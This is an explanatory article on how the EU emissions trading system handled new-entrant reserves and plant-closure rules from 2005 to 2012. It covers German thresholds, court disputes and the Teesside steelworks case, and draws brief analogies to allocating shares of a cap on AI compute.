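# New entrant reserves and plant closure rules in emissions trading, and what they imply for compute caps

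## How free allowances work, and why entry and closure are special cases

In emissions trading, a government caps the total emissions of a group of plants and divides the cap into allowances that the plants' owners can trade. In the European Union's system, each allowance is a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), and every year a plant must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to firms whose cuts would cost more.

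Governments have mostly given the first allowances to plants that were already running. They then have to decide whether to give allowances to plants that open later, and whether plants that close should still receive the allowances they were due. When the EU began trading in 2005, its member states gave free allowances to new plants and mostly took them away from plants that closed. Economists objected that both rules change what firms build and what they keep running, which a fixed gift of allowances would not do.

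### The basic terms in one example

In a hypothetical system with two installations (the plants or sites that must surrender allowances), a coal plant and a gas plant each generate 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. The coal plant emits one tonne of CO2 per MWh, or 100 tonnes a year, and the gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, or 40 tonnes a year. The government wants to cut the total of 140 tonnes by a tenth, so it issues 126 allowances.

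The regulator could auction the 126 allowances, which would raise €2,520 at €20 each. Or it could give them out without charge, which is called free allocation. Under grandfathering, which is free allocation in proportion to past emissions, the coal plant gets 90 allowances and the gas plant 36. The regulator could instead use a benchmark, which is a standard emission rate per unit of output or capacity. Dividing 126 allowances by 200 MWh gives a benchmark of 0.63 per MWh, so each plant gets 63 allowances for its 100 MWh. The gas plant then has 23 more than it needs, and the coal plant is 37 short.

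Using an allowance costs a firm the same whether it bought the allowance or received it free. If a coal plant generates one more MWh, it uses up an allowance that its owner could have sold for €20. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) treats this lost sale, the opportunity cost, as a production cost like labour, fuel or materials.

Updating means recalculating later free allocations from more recent activity. Suppose the coal plant cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes to 80, and the government uses the new figure for the next round of grandfathering. At the same rate of 90 per cent, the plant's allocation drops from 90 allowances to 72. A manager who expects this has a reason not to cut emissions.

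The value of CO2 allowances is large compared with the cost of cutting emissions. Åhman and colleagues give the example of a cap 5 per cent below existing emissions, with the cost of each further cut rising in a straight line from zero to the allowance price P. For every 100 tonnes of original emissions, the cuts cost ½ × 5 × P, or 2.5P. The remaining 95 allowances are worth 95P, 38 times as much. In the earlier American sulphur dioxide programme, the two amounts were similar.

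Free allocation helps win industry's consent, and it compensates owners for investments they made before a cap was announced. But Åhman and colleagues cite several studies in which free CO2 allowances overcompensated firms, because firms also recover much of the allowance cost from customers through higher prices.

### The EU system from 2005 to 2012

The EU scheme started on 1 January 2005 in 25 member states. Ellerman (2006), in *New Entrant and Closure Provisions*, counts about 11,400 installations, mostly fossil-fuel power stations and factories, that together emitted about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. A trial period ran from 2005 to 2007. The second period, from 2008 to 2012, coincided with the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty under which EU states had accepted emissions limits.

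The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) required each state to write its own national allocation plan, which set the total number of allowances for the period and how the state would divide them. States had to give away at least 95 per cent of allowances in the first period and 90 per cent in the second. From 2013, the European Union's *Auctioning of allowances* (2009) required states to auction every allowance that the rules did not assign free. Operators had to surrender their allowances for each calendar year by 30 April of the following year. An operator that fell short paid €40 per missing tonne in the first period and €100 after that, and still owed the allowances.

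The European Commission, the EU's executive, had three months to reject a plan that did not meet the directive's criteria. One of the eleven criteria in the directive's annex required a list of installations with the quantity of allowances intended for each. Another required the plan only to explain how new entrants would be able to begin participating. The Commission's *Guidance to assist Member States in the implementation of the criteria* (2004) named three acceptable ways. New entrants could buy allowances on the market or at periodic auctions, or the state could hold back part of its total as a new entrant reserve to give out free. All 25 states set up a reserve.

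The European Commission did not allow ex post adjustment, which means changing an allocation within a trading period after the state has granted it. A state could base an installation's allocation on past output or a forecast, but it could not later correct the allocation to match actual output. The Commission argued that such corrections would undermine the certainty firms need before they invest. The ban affected the plans of Germany and twelve other countries, according to *Emissions trading*, a notice from the German Emissions Trading Authority (DEHSt).

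Germany had wanted, among other things, to take allowances back from any installation whose annual emissions fell below 60 per cent of their level in the base period. It challenged the Commission's decision against such adjustments, and on 7 November 2007 the Court of First Instance (2007) annulled that decision because the Commission had not shown that downward adjustments broke the directive. By then the first period had less than two months left, and DEHSt had made no adjustments while the case was pending. The European Commission had already told states in its guidance for 2008–2012 that refusing such adjustments was essential to the development of the market.

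### Why a fixed gift changes no decision

The economic case for the ban rests on a simple result, and Ellerman gives the clearest derivation of it. Over a period short enough that a firm cannot change its equipment, its profit is

profit = pq − C(q, r) − v(rq − a)

Here p is the price of the product, q the firm's output, C the cost of production, r the emission rate per unit of output, v the price of an allowance and a the firm's fixed free allocation. C rises as q rises and as r falls, because cleaner production costs more. The firm's emissions are r times q, so the last bracket is the number of allowances it has to buy, or can sell if negative.

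The firm chooses q and r. Profit is at its highest where a small change in either one no longer adds anything, which gives two conditions:

p = ∂C/∂q + rv

v = −(1/q) × ∂C/∂r

Under the first condition, the firm expands output until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit plus the cost of the allowances that unit uses. Under the second, it cuts its emission rate until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as an allowance. The allocation a appears in neither condition because it adds va to profit whatever the firm does, so it does not affect the firm's choices.

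Suppose the coal plant's fuel and other running costs are €30 per MWh, it emits one tonne per MWh, and an allowance costs €20. It is then worth running only if electricity sells for at least €50 per MWh. At a price of €45 and without free allowances, a year's output of 100 MWh brings in €4,500 but costs €3,000 to produce, plus €2,000 for allowances, so the plant loses €500. Standing idle costs nothing. With 90 free allowances, the plant has to buy only ten, so it makes €1,300 if it runs. If it stands idle, the owner can sell all 90 for €1,800. Idling is better by €500 in both cases, because the free allowances are worth €1,800 to the owner whether or not the plant runs.

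The result also holds for investment. Ellerman adds a term for the yearly cost of capital and replaces current prices with those the firm expects over the plant's life. The price needed to justify building is higher, because it must cover the investment as well as running costs, but a fixed allocation a still drops out.

These results assume that firms maximise profit and are price takers, too small to move either the product price or the allowance price. Ellerman also assumes that a firm can combine any feasible level of output with any level of abatement, and warns that the results may differ where regulators intervene. Firms must believe, too, that their actions will not change their allocation. If managers expect the next national plan to use this period's emissions, then a depends on what they do today, even if the state has fixed the current allocation. The Commission had reportedly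 signalled that it wanted the second round of plans to keep to base years before 2005, which would have removed the incentive to emit more now to gain a larger allocation later.

The assumption that capital markets work well is probably the weakest. A firm that owns free allowances does not have to borrow to buy them, and lenders charge more to firms with weak cash flow or high exposure to volatile prices. Åhman and colleagues accept that even a one-time gift of allowances may therefore lower the cost of capital for incumbents, the firms already active when the government sets the rules, and give them an advantage over newcomers. The profit equation cannot be used to measure this advantage because it treats cash and credit as equivalent.

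### Allocations that depend on opening or staying open

Neutrality fails as soon as the firm can change a by its own decisions. The simplest case is the one the Commission banned. If a state adjusts the allocation to actual output and grants b allowances per unit, then a equals bq, and the first condition turns into

p = ∂C/∂q + v(r − b)

With b at 0.9, the coal plant needs a price of only €32 to keep generating, down from €50, because it now earns most of the allowance it uses for each extra MWh.

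Entry and closure rules have the same flaw, but it affects all-or-nothing decisions to open or close a plant. Suppose the coal plant's owner expects the price to stay at €45 and is considering closing the plant permanently. If the 90 allowances keep coming after closure, closing brings in €1,800 a year against €1,300 from running, so the owner closes the plant. If the state cancels them, closing brings in nothing, so the plant stays open. A new entrant reserve similarly encourages building, because a firm gets the allowances only if it builds and so counts their value towards the return on its investment.

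The Commission forbade states to tie allocations to output within a period, but let them tie allocations to whether a plant existed. Åhman and colleagues reasonably call the line between the two vague, because closure is only the extreme form of a fall in output. Under the ban, a plant that halved its production could keep its full allocation, while one that stopped producing would in most states lose its future allowances.

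Unlike the EU system, which was modelled on it, the American sulphur dioxide programme generally gave new plants no allowances, so they bought what they needed on the market. The owners of closed plants kept their allowances. Congress fixed the allocation in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Ellerman notes some exceptions for new plants, but only in a separate programme for nitrogen oxides, where the individual states decided. A federal rule of 2005 continued the sulphur dioxide allocation for decades, still based on the fuel that plants had burned between 1985 and 1987.

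That is close to what the profit equation implies, but it is hard to defend in public, and most EU states put fairness ahead of efficiency. Åhman and colleagues favour leaving allocations unchanged when a plant closes because it is more efficient, but they concede the force of the question "Why give allowances to somebody who doesn't need them?" They compare a permanent stream of free CO2 allowances to the land North American governments gave railroads in the nineteenth century.

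A cap on compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, would raise the same two questions. Developers often count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. A cap would limit the total compute that developers may use, or the chips they may hold, for stated AI purposes. If a regulator gave out shares of that total for free, in proportion to past use, it would have to decide what a developer that starts later receives and whether one that stops keeps its share.

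## What the 2005–2012 rules counted as entry and as closure

The EU's 2003 directive defined a new entrant but not closure, so each member state had to decide when an installation had stopped operating. The states also wrote their own formulas for how many allowances a new installation would get. An idle plant could therefore count as open under one state's rules and closed under another's, and identical new plants in different states could receive very different amounts.

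### New plants and extensions

Under Article 3(h) of the directive, an installation was a new entrant if it obtained its greenhouse gas permit after its state had sent the national allocation plan to the Commission. It was also a new entrant if the authorities updated its existing permit after that date because the plant had been extended or its nature or functioning had changed. The first plans were due by 31 March 2004. Later plans were due at least 18 months before a period began, so those for 2008–2012 were due by mid-2006.

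The definition of a new entrant applied to plants, not companies. If a power company with fifty plants built another one in 2005, the new plant was a new entrant. If a newly founded company bought one of the fifty, that plant remained an existing installation. Higher output did not count as entry either. An owner who ran an unchanged plant for 7,000 hours a year instead of 5,000 had to buy the extra allowances on the market.

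Germany's allocation law of August 2004 (Bundesgesetzblatt 2004) classified plants by the date they first went into regular operation. Plants running by the end of 2002 received allowances equal to their average past emissions, usually those of 2000–2002, multiplied by a reduction factor of 0.9709. Plants that started in 2003 or 2004 had too short a record for this, so their owners declared their expected emissions instead. Only plants that started after 31 December 2004 counted as new. The reduction factor did not apply to either later group, so these plants received about 3 per cent more allowances for each expected tonne than older plants received for each past tonne.

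German law treated an extension separately from the existing plant. If the owner of a 300-megawatt (MW) plant added 100 MW in 2006, the added 100 MW counted as new, while the original 300 MW kept an allocation based on past emissions. Owners of existing plants could also ask for their allocation to be set by the formula for new plants instead of by past emissions. That would have suited an efficient plant that had run unusually little between 2000 and 2002. Plants that switched to this formula did not draw on the reserve for new entrants.

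Åhman and colleagues point out that the directive did not explain how a new entrant in one period would become an existing installation in the next. A plant that opened in 2005 with an allocation based on a forecast would have about a year of real emissions data by the time its state drew up the second plan. The state could then keep using the forecast, switch to the real figures, or treat the plant like any other incumbent and cut its allocation.

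### Free reserves, and what happened if they ran short

All 25 states reserved free allowances for new entrants, although they only had to explain how entrants would get access to allowances. They usually handed out the reserve first-come, first-served.

Germany's law reserved only 9 million allowances for new entrants from 2005 to 2007, about 0.6 per cent of the 1,509 million tonne target for energy and industry over those three years. A new 1,000 MW coal plant running 7,500 hours a year, with an allocation of 0.75 allowances per megawatt-hour (MWh), would have received 5.6 million allowances in its first full year, so two such plants would have used up the reserve within that year.

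Under a strict queue, an owner who applied just before the reserve ran out got a full allocation, and the next applicant had to buy every allowance, even if their plants were identical. Italy and Poland planned to avoid this by buying allowances on the market for new entrants if demand exceeded the reserve. The two governments would have had to pay for these allowances, but the total cap would not have risen, because the allowances would have come from other firms.

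Germany made a similar promise, which gave early entrants certainty but would shrink the next period's reserve if the first one ran short. In that case, the environment ministry would commission an outside body to buy allowances with the body's own money and give them to entrants free of charge. The body would later receive the same number of allowances from the 2008–2012 reserve and could sell them. It could not hold first-period allowances for later use, because Germany cancelled any that remained after 30 April 2008.

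### How states calculated a new plant's allocation

A new plant has no past emissions to grandfather, so most states multiplied two numbers:

free allowances per year = benchmark × expected activity

Expected activity usually meant output. For products without a common benchmark, states often used the emission rate that a plant could reach with the best available technology. To define that technology, some states relied on EU reference documents, and others on national law or a 1996 EU directive on pollution permits, which let the authorities decide case by case. Poland's plan did not specify a method.

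Germany's formula started from the best emission rate a plant could reach, with a ceiling of 0.75 tonnes per MWh of electricity and a floor of 0.365. A new plant burning lignite, a low-grade coal, might emit 0.9 tonnes per MWh even with the best equipment, but would receive allowances for only 0.75. A very efficient gas plant that emitted 0.34 would receive allowances for 0.365. Because the rate depended on the fuel, a coal plant got about twice as many allowances as a gas plant for the same electricity, which affects what investors choose to build.

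Ellerman reports that Denmark's plan promised a new power plant 1,710 allowances a year for every MW of capacity, whatever fuel it burned. The government based that number on an efficient gas plant running 5,000 hours a year, which works out to 0.342 tonnes per MWh. A 400 MW plant would receive 684,000 allowances a year. In Germany, with the same 5,000 hours, it would receive 730,000 if it burned gas and 1.5 million, at the ceiling rate, if it burned coal.

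Finland, Austria and Italy also based activity on installed capacity and assumed a standard utilisation rate for each technology. But Finland and Denmark used different rates, although their energy systems were largely integrated. Italy applied common benchmarks across whole industries, including minerals and ceramics, where many other states judged each plant separately.

Sweden and Poland used a production forecast for each plant. Sweden was also much stricter about who could apply. Among energy plants, only those that produced both heat and electricity could draw on the reserve. The Swedish benchmark for these plants assumed a large share of renewable fuel, so an owner who burned only fossil fuels received far fewer allowances than the plant would need to cover its emissions.

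Owners had a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. Suppose the owner of the 400 MW gas plant expects it to run for 5,000 hours a year but tells the authorities 6,000. At the German rate of 0.365 allowances per MWh, the extra 1,000 hours bring in 146,000 allowances a year, worth €2.9 million at €20 each. Under the Commission's ban on ex post adjustment, the state could not take them back before the end of the period. It could base the next period's allocation on actual hours, but then the owner would have a reason to run the plant more.

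Åhman and colleagues prefer capacity to future output because it is much harder to misstate, but it is a cruder measure. A Danish plant built to run for only 1,000 hours a year, at times of peak demand, would get the same 1,710 allowances per MW as one that ran for 5,000. At the assumed emission rate, it would need 342 allowances per MW and could sell the other 1,368.

### Three ways to treat a closed plant

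Most states stopped issuing allowances to a plant that closed. In Finland and Spain, for example, the owner lost the plant's emissions permit and with it all later allocations, and could not move them to another plant. Germany, Italy, Austria and Poland also withdrew allowances, but their transfer rules let an owner who built a replacement keep them. Only Sweden and the Netherlands let the owner of a closed plant keep its allocation without building anything.

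The Swedish and Dutch approach gave owners only a limited benefit, because states issued allowances for one period at a time. An owner who closed a plant at the end of 2005 could keep the allocations for 2006 and 2007, but the state could stop allocating allowances to the plant from 2008. Åhman and colleagues conclude that the difference from other states may have been small in practice, and it probably was small for a plant with decades of working life left.

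States also used different tests for whether a plant had closed. Ellerman notes that closure often meant the retirement of the plant's environmental permit, while some states prescribed a minimum level of production. A mothballed plant, which its owner keeps in working order but does not run, counts as closed under the production test but as open under the permit test for as long as the owner keeps the permit.

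A mothballed plant could have trouble getting an allocation when it restarted. The German law defined the start of operation as the first time a plant went into regular service. On a literal reading, a plant from the 1980s that stood idle in 2005 and restarted in 2007 had lost its old allocation but could not claim a new one, because it had already started once.

The German law made an exception for owners who moved production between existing plants. If a company shut one cement works and made the same cement at another of its German works, it kept the first plant's allocation to the extent that the second took over its output. The two plants had to be comparable, and the company had to prove the additional output by 31 January each year. If the actual increase was smaller than the company had announced, the authorities recalculated the allocation.

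### The German thresholds of 10 and 60 per cent

Germany's national plan treated a plant as closed once it emitted less than 10 per cent of its average annual emissions in the base period. From the following year, the plant received no allowances. The government called any further allowances "a closure bonus" and argued that they would needlessly reduce the amount available to other plants.

If a plant stayed open but lower production pushed its emissions for a year below 60 per cent of the base-period average, the operator had until 30 April of the next year to return allowances equal to the fall in emissions. These allowances, and those the state no longer issued because of a closure, went into the new entrant reserve.

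The table shows how the two thresholds worked together for a plant that emitted 100,000 tonnes a year in the base period. With the reduction factor of 0.9709, the plant received 97,090 allowances a year. The table gives how many allowances the plant would keep each year if lower production held its emissions at the level shown.

| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Allowances kept with both thresholds | Allowances kept with the 10 per cent threshold only |
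|---|---|---|
| 61,000 | 97,090 | 97,090 |
| 59,000 | 56,090 | 97,090 |
| 11,000 | 8,090 | 97,090 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

With both thresholds in force, the largest loss comes at 60 per cent. An owner who lets emissions fall just below 60,000 tonnes loses about 40,000 allowances, worth €800,000 at €20 each. If emissions then fall below 10 per cent, the owner loses only about 7,000 more, because the plant has already returned most of its allocation.

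Without the 60 per cent rule, the whole loss moves to the lower threshold. A plant loses nothing at 11 per cent of its former output and €1.9 million a year at 9 per cent. The actual rules were close to this for most of the first period, because the Commission's ban covered the 60 per cent rule but not withdrawal on closure. Under the ban, a small drop in output at the lower threshold could therefore still trigger the whole loss.

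A switch from coal to biomass is the hardest case for any test based on emissions. The EU system counts CO2 emissions from biomass as zero, so a converted power plant can generate as much electricity as before while its recorded emissions drop almost to zero. Åhman and colleagues warn that the German thresholds would penalize such a switch, as well as cuts in production, if the authorities applied them strictly.

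The final law, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, was narrower than the plan. Its 60 per cent rule applied only where emissions had fallen because of lower production. Its closure section had no emissions threshold and covered only plants that had ceased operating. A converted plant that kept generating therefore had a good case for keeping its allocation. A coal plant running at 9 per cent of its old level counted as closed under the plan, but not clearly under the law. The law let the authorities check whether a plant was still operating but did not specify how much operation was enough.

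The date of closure also affected how many allowances an owner kept, because the authorities could not reclaim allowances issued before a plant stopped. States issued each year's allowances by the end of February, so an owner could keep that year's full allocation by shutting a plant in March rather than January.

### Replacement plants and the guarantees of 14 and 18 years

The German transfer rule applied when an operator opened a new plant within three months of closing an old one. The new plant had to be in Germany and make a comparable product. For its first four years, it received the allowances the old plant would have received, with the reduction factor applied. For the next 14 years, its allocation was based on its own emissions, with no reduction factor.

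The law dealt with several complications:

- If the new plant could not open within three months for technical or similar reasons, the operator had up to two years, but received allowances only from the date on which the new plant started.
- The new plant could also open up to two years before the old one closed. The time during which both ran then came off the 14 years.
- If the new plant had less capacity than the old one, the allocation shrank in proportion. If it had more, the operator could apply to the reserve for the difference.
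- A different company could build the replacement, provided that it had an agreement with the owner of the old plant.

The last of these provisions let companies sell the right to an old plant's allocation, but only to a buyer who was about to build a similar plant in Germany.

The government wanted the rule to speed up the replacement of old, inefficient plants. EnBW, one of Germany's four large power companies, objected that the rule mainly helped its competitor RWE. According to the Court of First Instance's *EnBW Energie Baden-Württemberg AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), EnBW complained to the Commission in June 2004 that RWE could replace old coal plants with cleaner ones, keep the old allocations for four years and sell the surplus.

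EnBW generated 37 per cent of its electricity in nuclear plants, compared with 16 per cent at RWE. A nuclear plant emits no CO2, so it had no allocation to transfer when it closed, even if its owner had to burn more coal or gas to replace the electricity. Germany offered a special allocation of 1.5 million tonnes a year for nuclear closures, but it covered only two plants, one of which belonged to EnBW. The court dismissed EnBW's case as inadmissible in April 2007, so it never decided whether the transfer rule was unfair.

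A new plant that did not replace an old one received its allocation under the new-entrant formula for its first 14 years. A replacement plant was guaranteed an allocation for 18 years, and for the first four it received the old plant's allocation. No other state in the comparison by Åhman and colleagues gave a guarantee nearly as long, and most promised nothing beyond the current period.

The guarantees mainly protected a plant from later cuts, and did not fix its number of allowances for all those years. If Germany reduced the allocations of other plants by 20 per cent in 2013, a plant that had opened in 2005 would still receive its full amount until the end of 2018. Other firms would have to make up the difference under the cap. The law already contained a similar mechanism. If allocations to plants other than additional new ones exceeded 495 million tonnes a year, the plants subject to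 the reduction factor had to absorb the excess.

Åhman and colleagues doubted in 2005 that the promise would survive later changes to the directive, but it failed before any such change. In its November 2006 ruling on Germany's plan for 2008–2012, the Commission rejected the guarantees because they would favour the plants that held them over comparable plants without them. Germany left them out of its 2007 law for the second period. Investors who had relied on a 14-year promise received at most three years of it.

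### The dispute over later corrections

To correct exaggerated forecasts, Germany required owners of plants that started in 2003 or later to report their actual production by 31 January each year. If it was lower than forecast, the authorities recalculated the allocation and the owner returned the surplus allowances. A plant that produced more than forecast got no extra allowances.

The Commission rejected these corrections on 7 July 2004, together with the 60 per cent rule and a provision for replacement plants with less capacity than the plants they replaced. Germany kept the provisions in the law it passed seven weeks later and challenged the decision in court in September. DEHSt put the number of installations affected at about 700 and the allowances involved at some five million a year. That was more than the three million a year in the original reserve, which would have received any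 returned allowances.

The case, T-374/04, depended on two of the criteria in the directive's annex. The first required states to list each installation's allowances, and the Commission took this to bar them from changing the numbers afterwards. The Court of First Instance disagreed, because the Commission had not shown that a duty to publish a list removed the states' freedom to correct it. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, states could amend both individual allocations and the plan itself under Article 11(1) of the directive.

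The other criterion forbade undue discrimination between companies. The Commission argued that later corrections favoured new entrants, because they could overestimate production in their applications and the authorities would check the forecasts less carefully. The court called this "manifestly contradictory and erroneous". An owner gains little from an inflated forecast if the state takes back the surplus every year. The court also found that the Commission had never explained whether new entrants and existing plants were in comparable situations.

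The judges accepted the Commission's economic point that corrections might discourage operators from producing less and so from emitting less. They held that this alone did not make the corrections unlawful, because the directive also aimed to encourage cleaner technology and protect fair competition. The corrections still subsidised output, as the profit equation predicts, but only up to the forecast level.

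By the time of the judgment, Germany had already chosen a different method for the second period. Its law for 2008–2012 calculated a new plant's allocation from its capacity and a standard utilisation rate for that type of plant, much as Denmark and Finland had done from the start. Because allocations no longer depended on a forecast for each plant, the authorities no longer had to correct exaggerated forecasts.

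The treatment of old power plants also changed. Under the 2004 law, the reduction factor was to fall by 0.15 from 2008 for coal plants more than 30 years old that fell short of set efficiency levels. Owners of lignite plants could avoid the penalty by replacing them within two years under the transfer rule. The law for the second period instead gave existing power plants allowances by benchmark, which put less efficient plants at a disadvantage whatever their age.

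## Why losing allowances on closure keeps plants running

The economic objection to cancelling a closed plant's allowances is that some owners will keep running plants they would close if they could keep the allowances. Allowances have a market price, so an owner can sell any that the plant does not use. Losing future allowances is therefore a cost of closing.

Each of these four steps can fail. If the allowance price drops close to zero, the owner has almost nothing to lose by closing. If a plant counts as open while it hardly operates, the owner can shut most of it and keep the allowances. Managers may ignore the value of allowances they received free. And if a foreign plant that pays nothing for its emissions would take over the production, it may be wrong to say that the domestic plant should close. The same steps would apply to an AI developer that lost its share of a compute cap by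 pausing.

### Ellerman's closure condition

Ellerman considers a plant that already exists, so its owner can no longer recover the investment by closing it. Without emissions trading, the owner keeps the plant open as long as the expected product price covers the running costs. With emissions trading, the lowest price at which it pays to stay open depends on what happens to the allowances:

p = ∂C/∂q + vr, if the owner keeps them after closing

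p = ∂C/∂q + v(r − ã/q), if closing forfeits them

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier profit equation, except that p and v are now the prices the owner expects over the next few years. The new term ã is the allocation the owner would lose by closing the plant. It covers all the remaining years for which the state has promised allowances, but the arithmetic is easier if ã and the output q are both yearly amounts.

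The coal plant in the first example had running costs of €30 per MWh, emitted one tonne per MWh and received 90 allowances a year, worth €20 each. The table gives the lowest electricity price at which its owner would keep it open as its yearly output falls.

| Yearly output (MWh) | Lowest price if the owner keeps the allowances after closing | Lowest price if closing forfeits them |
|---|---|---|
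| 100 | €50 | €32 |
| 80 | €50 | €27.50 |
| 60 | €50 | €20 |
| 40 | €50 | €5 |

The effect grows as the plant produces less, because the allocation stays at 90 and is spread over fewer MWh. Below 90 MWh a year, the plant receives more allowances than it uses. Its owner would then keep it open at prices under €30, at which it would have closed without emissions trading. Plants often produce less as they age, so the rule gives the most protection to the plants closest to retirement.

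The formula uses the cost of producing one more unit, although the owner is deciding whether to close the whole plant. That makes no difference here because every MWh costs the same €30. The owner of a real plant with fixed yearly costs for staff and maintenance would have to count those too.

An owner can keep a plant open without running it much. At an electricity price of €25 per MWh, the coal plant loses €25 on every MWh it produces, because it spends €30 and uses up an allowance worth €20. Its owner would produce only as much as the closure rule requires, which could be nothing if the plant only needs a valid permit. Ellerman therefore expects the main effect to be too much capacity, and only indirectly too much output.

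### Coal against gas at €18 a tonne

Åhman and colleagues show how the rule can reverse a company's choice of which plant to close. In their example, a company must close one of its two existing plants, which burn coal and gas respectively and can each generate 2.85 million MWh a year. The figures are averages from a simulation of American power plants, converted into euros. The allowance price is €18, and each plant's free allocation equals its expected emissions.

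| Cost per MWh | Coal plant | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and other operating costs | €28 | €32 |
| Allowances used | €20 | €10 |
| Full cost | €48 | €42 |
| Allocation lost by closing | €20 | €10 |
| Cost as the owner sees it | €28 | €32 |

If the owner keeps both allocations even after closing a plant, the coal plant is €6 per MWh more expensive to run, so the owner closes it. If closing a plant forfeits its allocation, coal costs €28 per MWh and gas €32, net of the allocation kept by running, so the owner closes the gas plant. At 2.85 million MWh, the wrong choice costs about €17 million a year if the allowance price reflects the damage from a tonne of CO2.

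A higher allowance price would not correct the owner's choice. Because each plant's allocation equals its emissions, the carbon cost and the forfeited allocation always cancel out. Even if allowances cost €180, the owner would still compare €28 for the coal plant with €32 for the other plant. The owner keeps the coal plant because it emits more, so closing it would forfeit more allowances. If both plants had an allocation worth €15 per MWh, the coal plant would come to €33 and the other to €27, and the owner would close the coal plant. Even then, both would have an advantage over any new plant that received no allowances.

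The example assumes that power companies pass the full cost of allowances on to their customers. Customers then pay for the allowances a plant uses, and the free allocation is pure gain for the firm. With partial pass-through, some of the allocation only offsets costs that customers do not cover, so the subsidy is worth less to the firm, as Åhman and colleagues note. The degree of pass-through should not affect the choice between the two plants, because both sell electricity at the same price and a lower price reduces their profits by the same amount per MWh. It matters more for whether either plant is worth keeping.

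Keeping the coal plant open does not raise total emissions as long as the cap binds, because other firms have to cut more, at a higher cost. Åhman and colleagues expect the rule to push up the allowance price. Ellerman thinks that in electricity markets the rule could raise or lower that price, depending on which plants the extra capacity displaces. When an old coal plant displaces a gas plant, as in this example, the demand for allowances rises.

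### Why pay a plant that no longer needs allowances?

The usual defence of withdrawing allowances is that a closed plant has no use for them. The objection to letting the owner keep them is even stronger if the plant would have closed without emissions trading. Åhman and colleagues call allowances for such a plant "anyway credits" and compare them to the "hot air" in the Kyoto Protocol, the spare emission rights of countries whose economies had shrunk since 1990.

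Letting the owner of such a plant keep the allowances does not change the owner's decision. It transfers wealth to the owner from taxpayers, who could have had the auction revenue, or from other firms, which could have had the allowances. Withdrawing allowances on closure does change the decision of an owner who is nearly indifferent between closing and staying open, like the owner of the coal plant. A regulator cannot easily tell the two kinds of owner apart, so it has to choose between overpaying some owners who would have closed anyway and keeping some inefficient plants open.

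The overpayment could become very large if the gift never ended. In theory, the owners of plants that no longer exist could one day be entitled to every allowance. Trading would still work, but the government would have no allowances left to compensate losses or reward cleaner production. The case for compensation also weakens over time, because plants typically lose 3 to 15 per cent of their value each year. However, Åhman and colleagues warn that the market may lose credibility if owners cannot be sure of keeping their allowances.

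Such payments have caused disputes in Britain, which now has its own emissions trading system. Unearthed's *Carbon freebies* (2023), an investigation published by Greenpeace, reported that one company had made £32 million on the carbon market after closing a factory and cutting hundreds of jobs. A Labour MP called on the government to close the "loophole". The end of blast-furnace steelmaking at Port Talbot in Wales also led to a similar dispute. According to Democracy for Sale's *Tata Steel closure leaves 2,800 jobless*, the plant's owners could gain tens of millions of pounds.

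### Production and jobs moving abroad

A better argument for withdrawal is that it discourages firms from moving production to countries without a carbon price. An owner with a permanent allocation could close a European steelworks, sell its allowances and import the same steel from a plant outside the system. World emissions might not fall. If the owner loses the allocation when the steelworks closes, moving production abroad costs more.

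The relocation argument challenges the last step of the case against withdrawal, which is that the coal plant should close because the gas plant costs less when both pay for their emissions. That comparison fails if the replacement is a foreign plant that does not pay. Ellerman points out that all producers in the European electricity market were in the trading system, while makers of industrial goods compete with firms outside it. So the argument does little to justify protecting power plants, but it could justify protecting cement or steel plants.

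A model of the American cement industry by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan offers some evidence that closure rules keep plants running. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results: a closure rule raised domestic production and reduced the shift of output abroad, at least for a time, but it also kept old, inefficient plants open for too long. Both effects come from the same incentive, so a government that uses the rule to keep production at home has to accept that some inefficient plants will stay open too long.

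How much protection industry needed is less clear. Platts reported that researchers interviewed almost 800 managers in six European countries and concluded that most of the sectors due to receive free allowances from 2013 would face no greater risk of closing or relocating if they had to pay for them. Managers had a reason to exaggerate that risk, so the finding is fairly persuasive, but it reflects what they expected, not what their firms later did.

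Free allowances did not guarantee jobs either. In Inside Climate News' *EU Urged to Claw Back Surplus Carbon Trading Permits*, Anna Pearson of the campaign group Sandbag complained that many companies were cutting jobs while they could still make windfall profits from carbon.

### The Teesside steelworks

All of these objections came up when the steelmaker Corus, owned by the Indian company Tata, stopped making steel on Teesside in north-east England. In *Broken contract leads to mothball of Teesside plant* (4 December 2009), Corus announced that it would mothball the blast furnace, the steelmaking plant and one set of coke ovens at the end of January. About 1,700 people would lose their jobs. Corus blamed an international consortium that had broken a contract with the plant. Corus planned to keep the Redcar coke ovens and some power generation running.

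The works had emitted 6.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year between 2006 and 2008 and was due to receive 7 million free allowances, worth around €100 million, every year until 2012. A political blog post, EU Referendum's *Double your money!* (2009), claimed that the trading system may have been "the deciding factor" and put the gain to the company at up to £1.2 billion. At the market price of the time, the site's allocations for 2010 to 2012 were worth about €300 million, so they could account for only a fraction of the claimed gain.

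The British government first told reporters that Corus would lose the allowances if the plant closed for more than 50 days, and that the state would then auction them, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Mines and Communities' *Carrying Carbon to Copenhagen* (2009). But two days later, Szabo's *Closed UK steel plant to get 2010 CO2 permits* reported that officials now thought Corus would probably keep its allocation as long as any activity covered by the trading system continued at the site.

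A parliamentary committee wanted Corus to spend any profit from the allowances on its workforce and the regional economy. UK ministers replied in the *Government’s response to the North East Regional Committee’s Second Report* (2010) that they had already issued the full 2010 allocation and had no power over what Corus did with it. The company would lose later allocations only if every covered activity on the site stopped.

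The closure rule therefore did nothing to keep the blast furnace open. It gave Corus a reason to keep at least one covered activity running, and either the coke ovens or the power generation would have been enough. In January 2010, Corus also decided to run the second set of coke ovens for another three years, which saved 120 jobs. Process Engineering's *Corus Taskforce has better news for Redcar* (2010) gives an improved market for coke as the company's reason. Although the three years would have ended almost exactly when the trading period did, the first set alone would have been enough to keep the allocation.

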